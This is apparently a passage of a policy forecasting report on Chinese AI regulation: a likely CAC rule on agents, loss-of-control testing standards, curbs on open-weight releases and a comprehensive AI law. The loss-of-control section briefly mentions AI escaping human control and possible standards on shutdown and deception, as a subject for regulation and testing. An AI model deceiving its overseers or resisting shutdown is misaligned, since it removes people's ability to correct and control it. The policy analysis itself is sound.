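A published CAC draft would outweigh everything in the table. The agency finished each of its five AI rules three to ten months after releasing the draft, although this record leaves out any drafts that stalled. Suppose a draft on agents is 80% likely to appear by the end of June 2027 if a rule is coming in time, and 5% likely if not. If the draft appeared, the likelihood ratio of 16 would replace the last row of the table and raise the probability of a rule in time to about 88%. If September 2027 ended without a draft, the probability would fall to a few per cent, since even the fastest of the five rules took three months.

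### Loss-of-control testing

This risk is not new, although version 3.0 describes behaviour that a laboratory can test. No one is clearly responsible for it, and it was not among TC260's priorities for 2026. A rule would have little legal basis, and a duty to delay the release of a model that fails testing would be expensive. The known incidents happened mostly abroad or in test environments.

A voluntary standard is therefore much more likely than a binding duty in the next year or so. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. People with that view would probably prefer testing AI to pausing its development.

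The earliest sign would probably be a TC260 project for a standard on shutdown or deception. CAICT could also publish results from its frontier safety tests, or include such tests in its standards for ethics review. The CAC could more quietly add a few questions to the security assessments public chatbots already go through. This would require no new agency or register, but it would not cover models that companies use only internally.

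A serious incident involving a Chinese model would change the forecast most. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, so there are many chances for such an incident. Sheehan and Angela Zhang would both expect a response, but Zhang's account suggests a more abrupt one. If the model belonged to an American company, officials might only repeat their warnings about American models.

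### Open-weight release

The commerce ministry has taken the lead here through its draft export list, and it has a legal way to restrict transfers abroad. But a ban on open releases would be expensive for start-ups that depend on them. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* argues that China's commitment to open models is real but rests on conditions that may not last.

In Tech Policy Press, Graham Webster of DigiChina considers what could change Beijing's mind about open models. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the platforms that people would need to reach a large audience. He finds it more plausible that a major cyberattack would, especially if others blamed a Chinese model, or a demonstration that an open model can help make a pathogen. Even then, officials might still allow the release but require developers to remove dangerous training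 data.

Webster also points out that the best Chinese open models are thought to be about six months behind the best American ones. Officials may expect new dangers to appear in America first, which would give them time to stop a Chinese release. This makes an incident abroad more useful for forecasting rules on open weights than rules on most other risks.

The main signs to watch are in the final export list and its paperwork:

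- whether new open-source releases keep their automatic licence
- whether applicants have to submit safety test results
- whether the ministries delay or refuse a release by a well-known company
- whether any rule covers release inside China as well as exports

A company's decision to keep a model closed is a weak sign of a coming crackdown. Webster thinks Alibaba had business reasons for offering its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through an online service, and the company returned to open releases with Qwen 3.8. Webster also warns against assuming that a crackdown must come eventually. Scholars spent years asking when China would democratise, and they might have learned more by studying how its politics worked.

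### A comprehensive AI law

The law is on the State Council's plan, and the legislature has the authority to pass it. Its cost is unknown because no official text exists. It is less clear which agency is responsible for the law, since the planning commission has publicly promised it but the CAC has written most of the existing rules. The scholars' drafts are a reasonable guide to which articles are possible, but they are almost no help in predicting timing.

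Sheehan's missed forecast is a good reason for caution. He based it on a State Council plan and on the history of internet regulation, where years of narrow rules led to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. China may still follow that path, but his evidence was more useful for predicting the direction of regulation than its timing.

The next important sign is the 2027 legislative plans. If the Standing Committee listed the law for a first reading, that would be strong evidence that the law is advancing. Another request for departments to research and draft it would be much weaker evidence. An official draft for public comment would be stronger evidence than a listing, and would show whether frontier models face testing or licensing. Another speech promising to "accelerate" the law should barely change the forecast, because officials made that promise repeatedly in 2026.

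Local rules may help forecast what national rules will contain. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, identified six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or AGI, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The policies mainly promoted development, but they also included provisions on safety testing and evaluation. If one of these jurisdictions made safety testing compulsory and its AI companies stayed, national drafters could cite that in response to objections that testing is too expensive.
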